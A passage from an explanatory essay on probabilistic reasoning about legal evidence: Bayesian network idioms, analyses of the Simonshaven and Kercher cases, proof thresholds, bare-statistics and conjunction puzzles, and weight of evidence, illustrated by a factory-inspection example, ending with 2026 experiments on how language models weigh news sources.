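whereas multiplying their separate ratios gives 28. The pair is even slightly weaker than the certificate alone, which has a ratio of 9.4. If the factory failed and there is a certificate anyway, the company is almost certainly concealing the failure, so a press release is almost certain to follow. If the factory passed, there is about a 10% chance that the company would not have bothered with one.

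The former inspector's statement depends only on the result, so we can still multiply by its likelihood ratio of 1/8. The posterior odds are 8.5 × 1/8 ≈ 1.07, and the probability that the factory passed is 0.52.

We can get the same answer by listing the four possible situations and multiplying across each row, starting from even prior odds. The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0829.

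| Situation | Prior × concealment × certificate × press release × statement | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, no concealment | 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.899 × 0.1 | 0.0423 | 51.0% |
| Passed, concealment | 0.5 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.6% |
| Failed, no concealment | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.222 × 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Failed, concealment | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.0400 | 48.3% |

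The probability of concealment is now 0.49. With only the certificate and the press release it was 0.055/0.478, or about 0.12, so the former inspector's statement has raised it fourfold without mentioning concealment. Much of this increase comes from explaining away. The statement makes a genuine pass a less likely explanation for the two documents, so concealment becomes a more likely one. Without the documents, the same statement would have raised the probability of concealment only from 0.055 to 0.09.

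The table also shows that evidence about concealment is what to look for next. Ruling out concealment would raise the probability of a pass to 0.998, and proving concealment would lower it to 0.01. More documents from the company would help little, because a company concealing a failure would produce them too.

### Idioms

Drawing a new network for every case is slow, and two analysts may represent the same piece of reasoning differently. *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) therefore proposed a set of reusable network fragments called idioms. *Follow the trace* (Vink, 2025) collects 19 idioms from the literature that are useful for forensic questions about what somebody did.

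The simplest is the evidence idiom, an arrow from a hypothesis to an item of evidence. The reliability idiom adds a second arrow into the item, from a node for the source's credibility. Suppose that a credible source's statement has a ratio of 99, and that a source who is not credible would make the statement half the time whatever the truth. If the source has a 90% chance of being credible, the ratio is

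$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.941}{0.059} \approx 16$$

A Bayesian network can represent cascaded inference as a graph, with a node for the source's credibility. The advantage is that new evidence updates this node along with the rest of the network. If other evidence contradicts the source, the source becomes less credible, and any other statements connected to the same credibility node become weaker evidence.

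Two statements from one person may also need an arrow between them. In *Building a Stronger Case*, Van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues model a Dutch shooting in which the main witness first put the suspect at the scene and later denied having seen him there. In their network, the second statement depends partly on the first. The probability that the suspect committed murder is 0.88 with only the first statement, 0.02 with only the second, and 0.59 with both. They chose the probabilities themselves to illustrate the method.

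An alibi is harder to represent, because the person giving it may have more reason to lie if the accused is guilty. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) includes an alibi in an invented murder case, where the defendant's partner says they were at the cinema together. Her statement has arrows from two nodes, one for whether the defendant killed the victim and one for her credibility. An analyst who thinks the partner would lie only if the defendant were guilty, to protect him, can add an arrow from guilt to her credibility. The factory's press release is a little like an alibi, and the concealment node plays a similar role.

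The opportunity idiom treats opportunity as a necessary cause of guilt, usually alongside motive. Both have arrows into the guilt node, and each has its own evidence.

### The Simonshaven case

In 2011 somebody killed a woman who was walking with her husband in a recreation area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven. The husband said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious. A court convicted the husband of killing her. Investigators then learned that another man had killed three other women in the same area, but the husband lost his appeal.

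Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, built a network of the case from idioms, in about 24 to 26 hours of work between four people. As the husband was certainly at the scene, they replaced the usual opportunity node with the number of people in the wood. His credibility has three possible influences: a criminal background, guilt, and confusion after a real attack. They entered the evidence in stages:

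| Evidence added | Probability that the husband is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Motive and physical capability | 21% |
| Associates said he owned the type of gun; a witness saw a car at a pumping station where he could have discarded it | 53% |
| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| A witness saw the couple making love in their car when he said they were walking | 96% |
| Police handled the scene badly and found nobody in the bushes | 80% |
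| Evidence about the other killer, and the husband's accusation | 46% |
| The other killer did not fit the husband's description | 74% |

The poor police work helps the husband's case because it could explain why no other attacker was found. How much each item changes the probability depends on the order in which the items are entered, because they are connected, but the final figure is 74% in any order.

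Fenton and colleagues consider this result reasonably robust. The network has 99 adjustable probabilities, and only seven of them could raise the probability of guilt above 95% if changed alone. But they also report that the probability of guilt would be just over 95% if only ten people had been in the wood, and that their later method for opportunity would probably have given a lower number of people than the network assumed. The case for doubt therefore depends heavily on how many people were in the wood, which nobody measured.

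Their treatment of credibility was also too simple, because one node covered both whether a witness was honest and whether the witness saw correctly. During the appeal, a visit to the scene showed that the witness who reported the lovemaking, and who seemed honest, could hardly have seen people in the car, let alone what they were doing.

Five other analyses used the same translated court documents, and *Editors' Review and Introduction* (Prakken, Bex and Mackor, 2020) compares all six. *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case* (Prakken, 2020) sets out the arguments on each side and shows which ones attack which. Under this method, the argument for guilt was "defensible", meaning that a reasonable person could accept or reject it, which was not enough to justify the conviction. The outcome depended mainly on whether the other killer was a plausible attacker and whether the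 police had searched properly for traces of such an attacker. In the later stages of Fenton and colleagues' network, the probability also changed most sharply at these points.

A scenario analysis compares complete accounts of what happened to find the one that best explains the evidence. In *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case* (2020), Peter van Koppen and Anne Ruth Mackor give special importance to facts that an account predicts before anyone knows them. The husband's story about a man in the bushes sounded far-fetched until evidence of the other attacks emerged.

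Mortera and Thompson show how a Bayesian network can account for what someone knew before making a statement. In their park case, the defendant says the killer was a Samoan man, and a consultant reports that an unknown DNA profile from the scene is much more common among Samoans than in most populations. On their figures, a guilty defendant would be certain to tell this story if he had already seen the report, but would have only a 5% chance of telling it if he had not. The story is therefore much better evidence of innocence if he told it before seeing the report. The network represents this with a node for what the defendant knew and an arrow from that node to his statement.

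The remaining analyses also disagreed. Christian Dahlman grouped dependent items into bundles, gave each bundle a single likelihood ratio, and found reasonable doubt. Floris Bex combined stories with arguments and judged the story of guilt better than two stories of innocence. Bart Verheij, using a formal system that links arguments, scenarios and probabilities, found guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But Bex and Verheij were trying to reconstruct the reasoning of the appeal court, which had convicted, so their results unsurprisingly favoured guilt. Prakken and colleagues say the exercise was not a controlled experiment, and it can't show which method is most accurate.

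### The Kercher case

Dawid and colleagues compared three kinds of graph using the evidence about a kitchen knife in the 2009 trial of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito for the murder of Meredith Kercher in Perugia. The court convicted them, but Italy's Supreme Court finally cleared them in 2015. Separate teams drew a Wigmore chart, a Bayesian network and a chain event graph from the same list of 49 propositions and pieces of testimony. They left out the DNA evidence, which experts had since found unreliable.

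The chart was good at exposing gaps and irrelevant material. A defence expert had testified that the fatal knife entered the larger wound two or three times. This seems irrelevant without the missing step, that the fatal knife was smaller than Sollecito's. The chart also set aside 20 of the 49 items because they had no bearing on whether Sollecito's knife fitted the wounds. One was that Knox had been worried when an inspector falsely told her that police had found blood on the knife. The court had treated her worry as evidence that Sollecito's knife might be the murder weapon.

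The Bayesian network groups related testimony into smaller networks inside a larger one. It has no arrows between the statements of three experts who spoke about whether there was a single knife. Dawid and colleagues point out that leaving out these arrows might be unreasonable if the experts had conferred. Dawid and colleagues also left most of the probabilities blank, so the network shows how the evidence is connected but doesn't give a probability that the knife was used.

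A chain event graph starts from a tree of possible stories. Here the first four branches were that Sollecito's knife caused both wounds, only the larger one, only the smaller one, or neither. Later branches cover subsequent events, such as whether somebody washed the knife. If two branches have the same possible continuations with the same probabilities, the analyst merges them. The graph keeps events in order, and a story can end early, whereas a Bayesian network needs probabilities even for situations that make no sense in one of the stories. But chain event graphs are usually larger, and Dawid and colleagues estimate that the software for them is about 30 years behind that for Bayesian networks.

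They conclude that charts suit lawyers, Bayesian networks suit forensic scientists and chain event graphs suit the police. They base this judgement on experience and did not test the graphs on any of these groups.

### Objections to modelling a whole case

*Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* lists several networks that cover entire cases, including Sacco and Vanzetti and a recent Dutch supermarket robbery. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, argues that analysing a full case this way is not feasible, partly because assigning the probabilities raises serious problems. For example, the Simonshaven network requires the probability that police would miss a killer in the bushes if they handled the scene badly. Fenton and colleagues set it at 0.5, a value they could not have checked against any data.

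Mackor (2025) reviews Dutch court rulings on whole-case models. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, respond to Mackor's concerns about where prior probabilities come from. They argue that a lack of frequency data can be overcome, because a probability represents what the decision-maker knows. Fenton and colleagues add that judges and jurors make these judgements anyway, and that writing them down as numbers at least lets others challenge them. These are good arguments for using numbers, but they give no reason to trust a particular result, which can change greatly with the assumptions. For example, if we assume that 2% of failing companies would conceal the failure, instead of 10%, the factory's 0.52 becomes 0.84.

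People can also disagree about the network's structure. Dawid and colleagues expect that different teams would almost certainly draw quite different networks, and their own three graphs linked the same propositions in different ways. Fenton and colleagues found more agreement when each of them drafted a network alone before their workshop. The drafts had reasonably consistent variables and arrows and differed mainly in detail. But all four used the same idioms, which three of them had invented, so people new to the method would probably agree less.

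Vlek and colleagues try to make the choice of variables less arbitrary by starting from scenarios. Each scenario has its own node with arrows to all its events, and if the scenario is true, all its events must be true. Evidence for one event then supports the whole scenario. For instance, coming home to a broken window makes a burglary more likely, and with it the loss of valuables. Vlek and colleagues used the method to build a network of another complex Dutch case, the Anjum murders.

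Tables can also become unmanageable. A yes/no node with three yes/no parents needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten parents needs 1,024. Analysts therefore add intermediate nodes, use logical rules to fill in some tables, and divide the network into modules. The factory network, which has six yes/no nodes including the article, needs 15 numbers, while a single table of every combination would need 63. Analysts can also leave evidence out, as Fenton and colleagues did to keep their network readable, but then they have to decide what is unimportant before seeing how it would affect the result.

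Rival stories are also hard to fit into one network. The prosecution and defence may disagree about which events matter and what causes what, yet exactly one of their stories has to be true in the network. One solution is to add a constraint node that enforces this. Vink describes an objection by Ronald Meester and Klaas Slooten, who found that the constraint itself can change the prior probabilities. Suppose two stories have separate nodes with prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Requiring exactly one to be true gives them weights of 0.3 × 0.3 and 0.7 × 0.7, so the first story's probability falls to about 0.16 before anyone enters evidence. Fenton and colleagues use a more elaborate constraint to avoid this, but Vink prefers to build a separate network for each hypothesis when the aim is a likelihood ratio.

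Neil and colleagues also keep the networks separate, and average their results. If f stands for the known facts and m for a model, the probability of guilt is

$$P(\text{guilt} \mid f) = \sum_m w_m \, P(\text{guilt} \mid f, m)$$

where the weight w<sub>m</sub> depends on how plausible the model seemed at the start and how probable it makes the facts. In their invented murder case, the prosecution relies on an earlier threat, an eyewitness and DNA, and the defence on the cinema alibi and the defendant's friendship with the victim. The fact-finder starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Assuming guilt, the prosecution's model gives the facts a probability of 0.33. Assuming innocence, the defence's model gives them 0.05, mainly because it ignores four of them and each ignored fact counts as a coin toss. The prosecution's weight rises to 0.96, and so does the averaged probability of guilt.

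The prosecution's case becomes much weaker under cross-examination. Security video appears to show the defendant at the cinema, it emerges that the eyewitness failed to pick him out of an identity parade, and the witness to the threat admits belonging to a rival gang. The defence also now attributes the DNA to his frequent visits to the scene. The enlarged set of facts has a probability of only 0.00001 under the prosecution's model, compared with 0.091 under the defence's, and the averaged probability of guilt falls to 0.0003. A single combined network gives 0.003, which is ten times as high but would lead to the same verdict.

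Averaging lets each side keep its own account of what caused what, but it adds new judgements. The fact-finder must choose the starting weights, and in the example the video's assumed probability of 0.001 under the prosecution's model accounts for a thousandfold drop by itself. The result can also be meaningless if neither model is right, as Neil and colleagues acknowledge, but it may still look like a reasonable compromise.

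In real trials, the truth is rarely known independently of the evidence, so it is hard to check these networks against what happened. A simulated crime avoids this problem because its programmer knows who did what. Suppose a computer generates 100,000 factories according to the concealment network, half of which fail. On average, about 8,290 of them would have a certificate, a press release and a former inspector's statement that the factory failed, and about 4,280 of those, or 52%, would have passed. An analyst who multiplied the three separate ratios would give each of the 8,290 a 78% chance of having passed. A test like this can catch a missing common cause, but estimating how often companies conceal a failure requires data from real companies.

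## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The network in the factory example gives a probability of 0.52 that the factory passed, but that number alone doesn't determine what the assistant should tell the user. The simplest rule is to accept a claim when its probability is above a threshold, and to set the threshold by comparing how bad it would be to accept a false claim with how bad it would be to fail to accept a true one.

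### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability of the claim. Suppose that accepting a false claim costs a, rejecting a true one costs b, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)a and the expected cost of rejecting is pb, so accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{a}{b} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

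The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.9 if accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), supporters of this approach read the standard of proof as a probability above 0.5 in civil cases and above, say, 0.95 in criminal cases. This would explain how one jury could acquit O.J. Simpson of murder while another held him liable for the same killings.

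In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) bases the costs of mistaken verdicts on the punishment. False convictions and false acquittals are both unjust, but only a false conviction inflicts undeserved punishment. If that makes it s times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is s/(s + 1). As an illustration, Günther counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity, so a 30-year sentence for murder gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91. This matches the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But by the same conversion, a four-year sentence, the Dutch maximum for shoplifting, gives a threshold of only 0.57. Few judges would call that proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the costs presumably include more than the length of the sentence.

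The ratio of false acquittals to false convictions depends on who comes to trial as well as on the threshold, so a threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee nine false acquittals for each false conviction. If every defendant had a 0.95 probability of guilt, the court would convict them all. One conviction in twenty would be false, and there would be no false acquittals.

Unlike a court, the assistant can also answer that it doesn't know. Suppose a wrong answer of either kind carries a penalty of 10, and "the evidence doesn't settle this" carries a penalty of 1. If p is the probability that "passed" is correct, answering "passed" has an expected penalty of 10(1 − p), which is less than 1 only if p > 0.9. Similarly, answering "failed" has an expected penalty of 10p, which is less than 1 only if p < 0.1. At p = 0.52, the assistant should answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

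### Bare statistics

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. There were no tickets, and no witness could say who had paid. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is 0.501, which is above the civil threshold. The organisers could therefore sue all 1,000 people and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

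The legal scholar Laurence Tribe had discussed a similar case in 1971, based on a real lawsuit from 1945. A bus runs down a pedestrian, nobody can identify it, and one company owns 80% of the buses in town. Most people think neither claim should succeed on the statistics alone. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In another version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, so each has a 0.99 probability of guilt.

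For the bus, a good reply is that the missing evidence is itself informative. A pedestrian with a genuine claim could usually find a timetable, a driver's log or a damaged bus, so if she offers only market shares, the probability that her claim is true should fall. This reply doesn't work for the rodeo, where there is no other evidence to find. The best reply there is Christian Dahlman's argument that if a court accepted the attendance figures, nobody would have a reason to pay, because paying would not protect them from losing in court. The derivation above included only the harm from a mistake in the case itself. If it also included the effect on future behaviour, the threshold rule would not require the court to find against the spectators.

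This seems right but incomplete, because the verdict would still feel unfair to a spectator who had paid, even if nobody else heard about it. Some philosophers therefore add a second requirement. Günther (2025), in *Legal Proof Should Be Justified Belief of Guilt*, requires both a high probability of guilt and a justified belief in it, which bare statistics cannot provide. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, argue that a profile may support a generic hypothesis about a defendant but is not evidence that the defendant committed the particular crime.

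Another proposal is to look at the likelihood ratio. The attendance figures would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid, so on this view their ratio is 1, but Dahlman thinks it is well above 1 under plausible assumptions. A DNA match is different because it would be very unlikely if somebody else had left the sample. Some American appeal courts have ruled that a match from a database search can be enough to convict without other evidence.

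An assistant could easily make the rodeo organisers' mistake of judging a single case by the overall rate alone. If 95% of factories pass their inspections, an assistant that ignored the documents and always answered "passed" would be right 95% of the time, but wrong about every factory that failed.

### Which statistics?

The 95% figure may not be the right prior, because the factory might also belong to a group with a lower pass rate, such as factories with an earlier violation. This is the reference class problem. The choice of class almost completely determines the answer here because the documents nearly cancel each other out. Their combined likelihood ratio is only 1.07, which raises a prior of 0.7 to 0.71 and leaves a prior of 0.95 at about 0.95.

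The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a real dispute of this kind. In December 1991 Charles Shonubi arrived at JFK airport in New York with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract, after seven earlier trips between the United States and Nigeria. The prosecution's expert estimated how much he had carried on those earlier trips by simulating 100,000 series of seven trips, using the loads of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport. The simulations gave a 99% probability that he had carried at least 2,090 grams in total across the seven trips. But Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors as a group smuggle practically no heroin.

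The mathematician James Franklin proposes defining the class by the features that the data show to be related to the outcome. This rules out toll collectors but leaves harder choices. Another expert pointed out that smugglers might carry more as they gained experience, and the data did not show how many earlier trips each person had made. A more practical approach is to try several reasonable classes or models and see whether the decision changes. Later analyses left it uncertain whether Shonubi had carried more than 3,000 grams in total, but supported a total above 1,000 grams even under the assumptions most favourable to him.

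The problem remains even without statistics. A juror judging a nervous witness has to decide whether to compare the witness with nervous people, with eyewitnesses or with friends of the accused. Bozza and colleagues add that someone always has to judge whether a frequency is relevant. If local residents commit 80% of the burglaries in a district, that figure may be of little use in assessing a suspect whom police caught at a train station.

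### Two elements at 0.7

Cohen also raised the conjunction problem. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove two independent elements, and proves each to a probability of 0.7. Both probabilities are above 0.5, but the probability that both elements are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The plaintiff therefore loses under the threshold rule, whereas common-law courts seem to treat a claim as proved once each element is proved.

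The elements of a real claim are often connected. If two elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. On the factory's key list, the inspectorate cannot have recorded a pass without inspecting the factory, so the probability that both penultimate propositions are true equals the probability of the second.

Dawid suggested measuring support for independent elements by likelihood ratios. Suppose each element starts with a probability of 0.5, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3 raises it to 0.7. The probability that both elements are true then rises from 0.25 to only 0.49, but the combined evidence has a ratio of about 2.9, which is higher than 7/3. Rafal Urbaniak has shown that in other cases the combined ratio can be lower than the separate ones. Edward Cheng proposed comparing the plaintiff's full claim with each specific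 alternative. In this example the full claim is the most probable, at 0.49, compared with 0.21 for the first element alone, 0.21 for the second alone and 0.09 for neither. But the defendant only needs one of those alternatives to be true, and together they have a probability of 0.51.

The most convincing reply is to apply the threshold to the whole claim and accept that checking each element separately can give the wrong verdict. A court that found for the plaintiff in every such case would be wrong slightly more often than right.

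### Mathematics at trial

Tribe's 1971 article, which gave the debate the name "trial by mathematics", warned that formulas would impress jurors too much. Jurors might overlook evidence that is hard to quantify, and those who thought their role was mechanical would forget what Tribe called their "humanizing function". Defenders of probability answer that thresholds can vary with what is at stake and that jurors who understand numbers are less likely to be intimidated by them. Defenders can also use thresholds to study how courts trade one kind of mistake against the other, without asking any juror to calculate.

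In *R v Adams*, the English Court of Appeal considered a rape case in which jurors had been asked to weigh the evidence by calculation. The only evidence against Denis Adams was a DNA match, and the prosecution's expert put the probability of a random match at 1 in 200 million. The victim did not pick Adams out of a line-up and first described a man aged 20 to 25, while Adams was 37 and had an alibi. According to the Open University, the defence expert invited the jurors to assess every item of evidence numerically, and the prosecution accepted this method as valid.

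A juror might start with odds of 1 to 200,000 because about that many men could have committed the crime. If the juror gave the victim's failure to identify Adams a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and the alibi a ratio of 1/2, the odds before the DNA evidence would be 1 to 3.6 million. The DNA match would raise them to about 56 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If the match probability were 1 in 2 million, the probability of guilt would be only 0.36. Without such a calculation, a juror might think that either match probability settled the case.

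The jury convicted. *Regina v Adams*, a summary of the case, records that the Court of Appeal allowed Adams's appeal in April 1996 but objected that Bayes' theorem takes juries into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* points out that neither side had contested the use of the method, so the court heard no argument about it and did not intend its remarks to be conclusive. The defence tried the method again at the retrial, and the second jury also convicted. The Court of Appeal then dismissed a further appeal and rejected the method more firmly.

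The court had a point about asking a jury to learn a new method during a trial, but it is much less clear that judges should avoid probability. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a mathematician and an English High Court judge, criticise a 2018 Court of Appeal decision that attacked probabilistic reasoning in a family case. They argue that the laws of probability help fact-finders avoid contradicting themselves, but they do not claim that Bayesian analysis is necessary or sufficient for good fact-finding.

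The dispute has since moved to whether anyone should model a whole case. *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* (Mackor, 2025) starts with the Breda Six case, in which the Dutch prosecution submitted a Bayesian report on all the evidence. In 2015 the appeal court in The Hague put the report aside because experts disagreed about whether the method was reliable in complex cases. Another appeal court mistakenly complained in 2018 that the method assumes all evidence is independent. The factory network shows that it does not. Mackor agrees with the courts' decisions, but on the ground that an expert who chooses the hypotheses, the evidence and the probabilities is doing the judge's job. Judges could still build a network themselves, with help from a forensic adviser, to check a conclusion they had reached in the usual way.

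Spaić (2026), in *What Goes Around Comes Around*, replies that the choices are just as contestable when judges make them, and that nobody has explained which result to accept if the network and the judges disagree. The second point seems weaker, because a disagreement is a reason to look for a mistake even without a rule about which result to believe, as it is when an accountant gets two different totals. Spaić's worry about the adviser is harder to dismiss, because lawyers can challenge an expert's report in court but cannot challenge advice that judges receive in private. Publishing the network with the judgment would partly solve this.

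Some difficulties would remain even with better numbers. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* argues that ordinary Bayesian networks cannot easily represent how evidence about what happened combines with evidence about who did it.

### Comparing explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo want to replace thresholds altogether. Pardo and Allen (2007) describe proof at trial as inference to the best explanation, in which fact-finders compare accounts of what happened and choose the one that best explains the evidence. Under this theory, called relative plausibility, the party with the better explanation wins a civil case. In *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility*, Allen and Pardo (2023) say there is reasonable doubt in a criminal case if the prosecution has no plausible explanation, or if the defence has a plausible one, even if the prosecution's is more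 plausible.

This is probably closer to how people think about the factory. If the factory passed, the certificate and press release are easy to explain, but the former inspector must be mistaken or lying. If it failed, the inspector's statement is easy to explain, but somebody must have forged the certificate. Each account needs one awkward assumption, and neither is clearly better. If the company were on trial for forgery, the innocent explanation would be plausible enough to create reasonable doubt.

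Critics object that the theory doesn't explain what "plausible" means. Schwartz and Sober find at least three readings. Plausibility could be ordinary probability without the 0.5 threshold, probability applied only to whole claims, or something with its own rules, which Allen and Pardo would have to state. On the first reading, the conjunction problem comes back. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, likes the theory as a description of what fact-finders do but thinks it is compatible with Bayesian reasoning. Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, considers it incomplete even as a description.

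Allen and Pardo reply to twenty commentaries in *Clarifying relative plausibility* and add detail to answer the charge that their theory is ambiguous. They think people judge explanations by familiar criteria such as consistency, simplicity, coverage of the evidence and fit with what they already know, and that no formula combines these criteria. They also complain that probabilists have no objective way to measure the strength of evidence. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, thinks this measurement problem and the conjunction problem affect both relative plausibility and probabilism, but that neither problem seriously threatens accuracy.

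The answer is reasonable for jurors, who compare explanations all the time without defining plausibility, but less satisfactory for an analysis that other people have to audit. A reviewer can change the forgery rate and recalculate the result, but cannot test in the same way a judgement that one story is "more plausible" overall.

### Weight of evidence

A probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. John Maynard Keynes raised this problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and called the amount of evidence "weight". New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises the probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. In the factory example, the probability was 0.5 before anyone read the documents and is 0.52 now, although the analyst knows much more.

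Weight affects how easily a probability changes. Suppose every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. The probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5, but if that toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next rises to 0.67. If the coin had already landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, one more head would raise the probability only from 0.5 to 0.5005.

Dale Nance argues in a 2016 book on burdens of proof that a court should ask both what its evidence shows and whether it has the evidence one would reasonably expect to see. By this second test, the factory file is incomplete because nobody has checked the inspectorate's own records.

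An analyst can record this kind of ignorance in several ways. The simplest is a range. If between 2% and 30% of failing companies would conceal the failure, and the other numbers stay the same, the probability of a pass ranges from 0.84 (at 2%) to 0.26 (at 30%). This range doesn't overstate what the analyst knows, but it also doesn't show which values are more likely.

The analyst could instead assign probabilities to the possible rates. Suppose 2%, 10% and 30% are equally likely at the start, and the probabilities of a pass at these rates are 0.84, 0.52 and 0.26. The documents make the 30% rate more likely, because such documents are more likely when concealment is common. After the documents, the three rates have probabilities of 0.17, 0.28 and 0.55. Weighting by these gives an overall probability of a pass of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for a simple average. Only the 0.43 matters for a decision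 made now, but the spread across the three rates matters for deciding whether to investigate further.

Belief functions, which Glenn Shafer developed in 1976 from earlier work by Arthur Dempster, allow some belief to stay uncommitted, assigned neither to a claim nor to its negation. Cohen complained that in ordinary probability, weak evidence for a claim looks like strong evidence against it. If the probability that the defendant was in a bar is only 0.2 after hearing a rumour, the probability that the defendant was somewhere else must be 0.8, even though the rumour doesn't support that. A probabilist can reply that the rumour's likelihood ratio is just above 1, so it slightly favours the bar, and that the 0.8 comes mostly from the prior. Shafer's approach doesn't need a prior, and it can assign 0.2 to the bar and leave the other 0.8 uncommitted.

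Suppose a source with a reliability of 0.7 reports that the factory passed. Shafer's discounting starts with the belief that a perfectly reliable source would justify, which here is 1 for "passed". It multiplies this by 0.7 and assigns the remaining 0.3 to "passed or failed":

| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The factory passed | 0.7 | 1 |
| The factory failed | 0 | 0.3 |

Belief is the amount committed to a statement. Plausibility, used here as a technical term unrelated to Allen and Pardo's theory, is 1 minus the belief in the statement's opposite. The 0.3 does not count as evidence of a fail, since an unreliable source may still happen to be right.

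A Bayesian has to assume how an unreliable source behaves. If it would report a pass half the time regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.15, and prior odds of 1:1 give a probability of 0.85. The belief function avoids that assumption, but the user must still choose how to act on a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1. A cautious user with a threshold of 0.9 would compare the belief with that threshold and wait for more evidence.

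Belief functions can also overstate the evidence when one source copies another. Under Dempster's rule for combining sources, if two independent sources, each with a reliability of 0.7, both report a pass, the resulting belief is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If the second source merely copied the first, the belief should stay at 0.7.

### Checking the register

With a probability of 0.52 and an obvious gap in the evidence, the assistant should consult the inspectorate's public register before it answers. Suppose the register shows a pass with probability 0.99 if the factory passed and 0.02 if it failed, to allow for clerical errors and late updates. An entry showing a pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.02 = 49.5, and the absence of one has a ratio of 0.01/0.98, or about 1/98. Starting from the network's odds of 1.07, the two possible results are

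$$1.07 \times 49.5 \approx 53 \;\;(\text{probability } 0.98) \qquad\qquad 1.07 \times \tfrac{1}{98} \approx 0.011 \;\;(\text{probability } 0.01)$$

Either result from the register would let the assistant give a definite answer under the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1. If it had to answer without the register, it would say "passed" and have a 48% chance of being wrong. Checking the register lowers that chance to 0.48 × 0.02 + 0.52 × 0.01, or about 1.5%. The check is therefore worth doing if the trouble it takes is less than about 47% of the harm from a wrong answer, and looking up a public register takes almost no trouble.

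The register also makes the choice of reference class less important, though it still matters. If the analyst had started from a 95% pass rate, a pass in the register would give a probability of 0.999, but a missing pass would still leave a probability of 0.17. The assistant would then need to ask the inspectorate directly.

These figures hold only if the company cannot influence the register. If an inspector took a bribe to record a false pass, the certificate and the register entry would both be wrong for the same reason, and the network would need a bribery node with arrows to both. If the register is unavailable, the assistant should tell the user that the documents are not enough to answer the question and that the inspectorate can settle it.

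## How language models weigh sources without a formal method

An assistant that reads the four factory documents has to give each of them some weight, even if nobody has told it about likelihood ratios. Experiments from 2026 show three ways models get this wrong, each with a different remedy. A model can misjudge a source's reliability, in which case it needs better information about sources. It can judge the reliability correctly but fail to use that judgement in its answer, in which case it needs a procedure for doing so. Or it can count a repeated claim as confirmation, in which case somebody has to track where each document came from.

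### Reliability and popularity

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a test built from 4,248 questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. A model first answers a question by itself. It then sees a figure attributed to a named news site and answers again. The figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The site is one of 132 real news sites with known scores for reliability and popularity.

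Over nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, the amount a model changed its answer was only weakly related to the reliability of the site a claim came from (rank correlation 0.03) and to the site's popularity (0.07), though the correlation with popularity was about twice as large. When the same claim came from two sites, the more reliable site produced the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time. Models also barely distinguished helpful claims from harmful ones. In 21.3% of all trials, a model with a wrong answer moved closer to the truth, and in 22.1% it moved further away.

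These correlations may make the models look worse than they are. A model that knows the answer should ignore a false figure even from a reliable site, and GPT-5 kept its correct answers 92% of the time. But the models did much better on one measure when the prompt changed, so they do have room to improve on this test.

Under the changed prompt, models had to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 and then change their answers more for reliable sites. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' actual scores, so they were somewhat informative but often wrong. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. Even a consistent model would score below 1 here, because the size of a change also depends on how far the claim is from the first answer. Still, 0.46 suggests that models often made little use of their ratings. With both problems present,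 the correlation between the changes and the sites' actual reliability was only 0.089.

Prompting models to treat the task as Bayesian updating made them more sensitive to reliability, but they changed their answers too much and gave up more correct ones. Asking them first whether their original answer was right helped them keep correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning made them somewhat better at telling good claims from bad.

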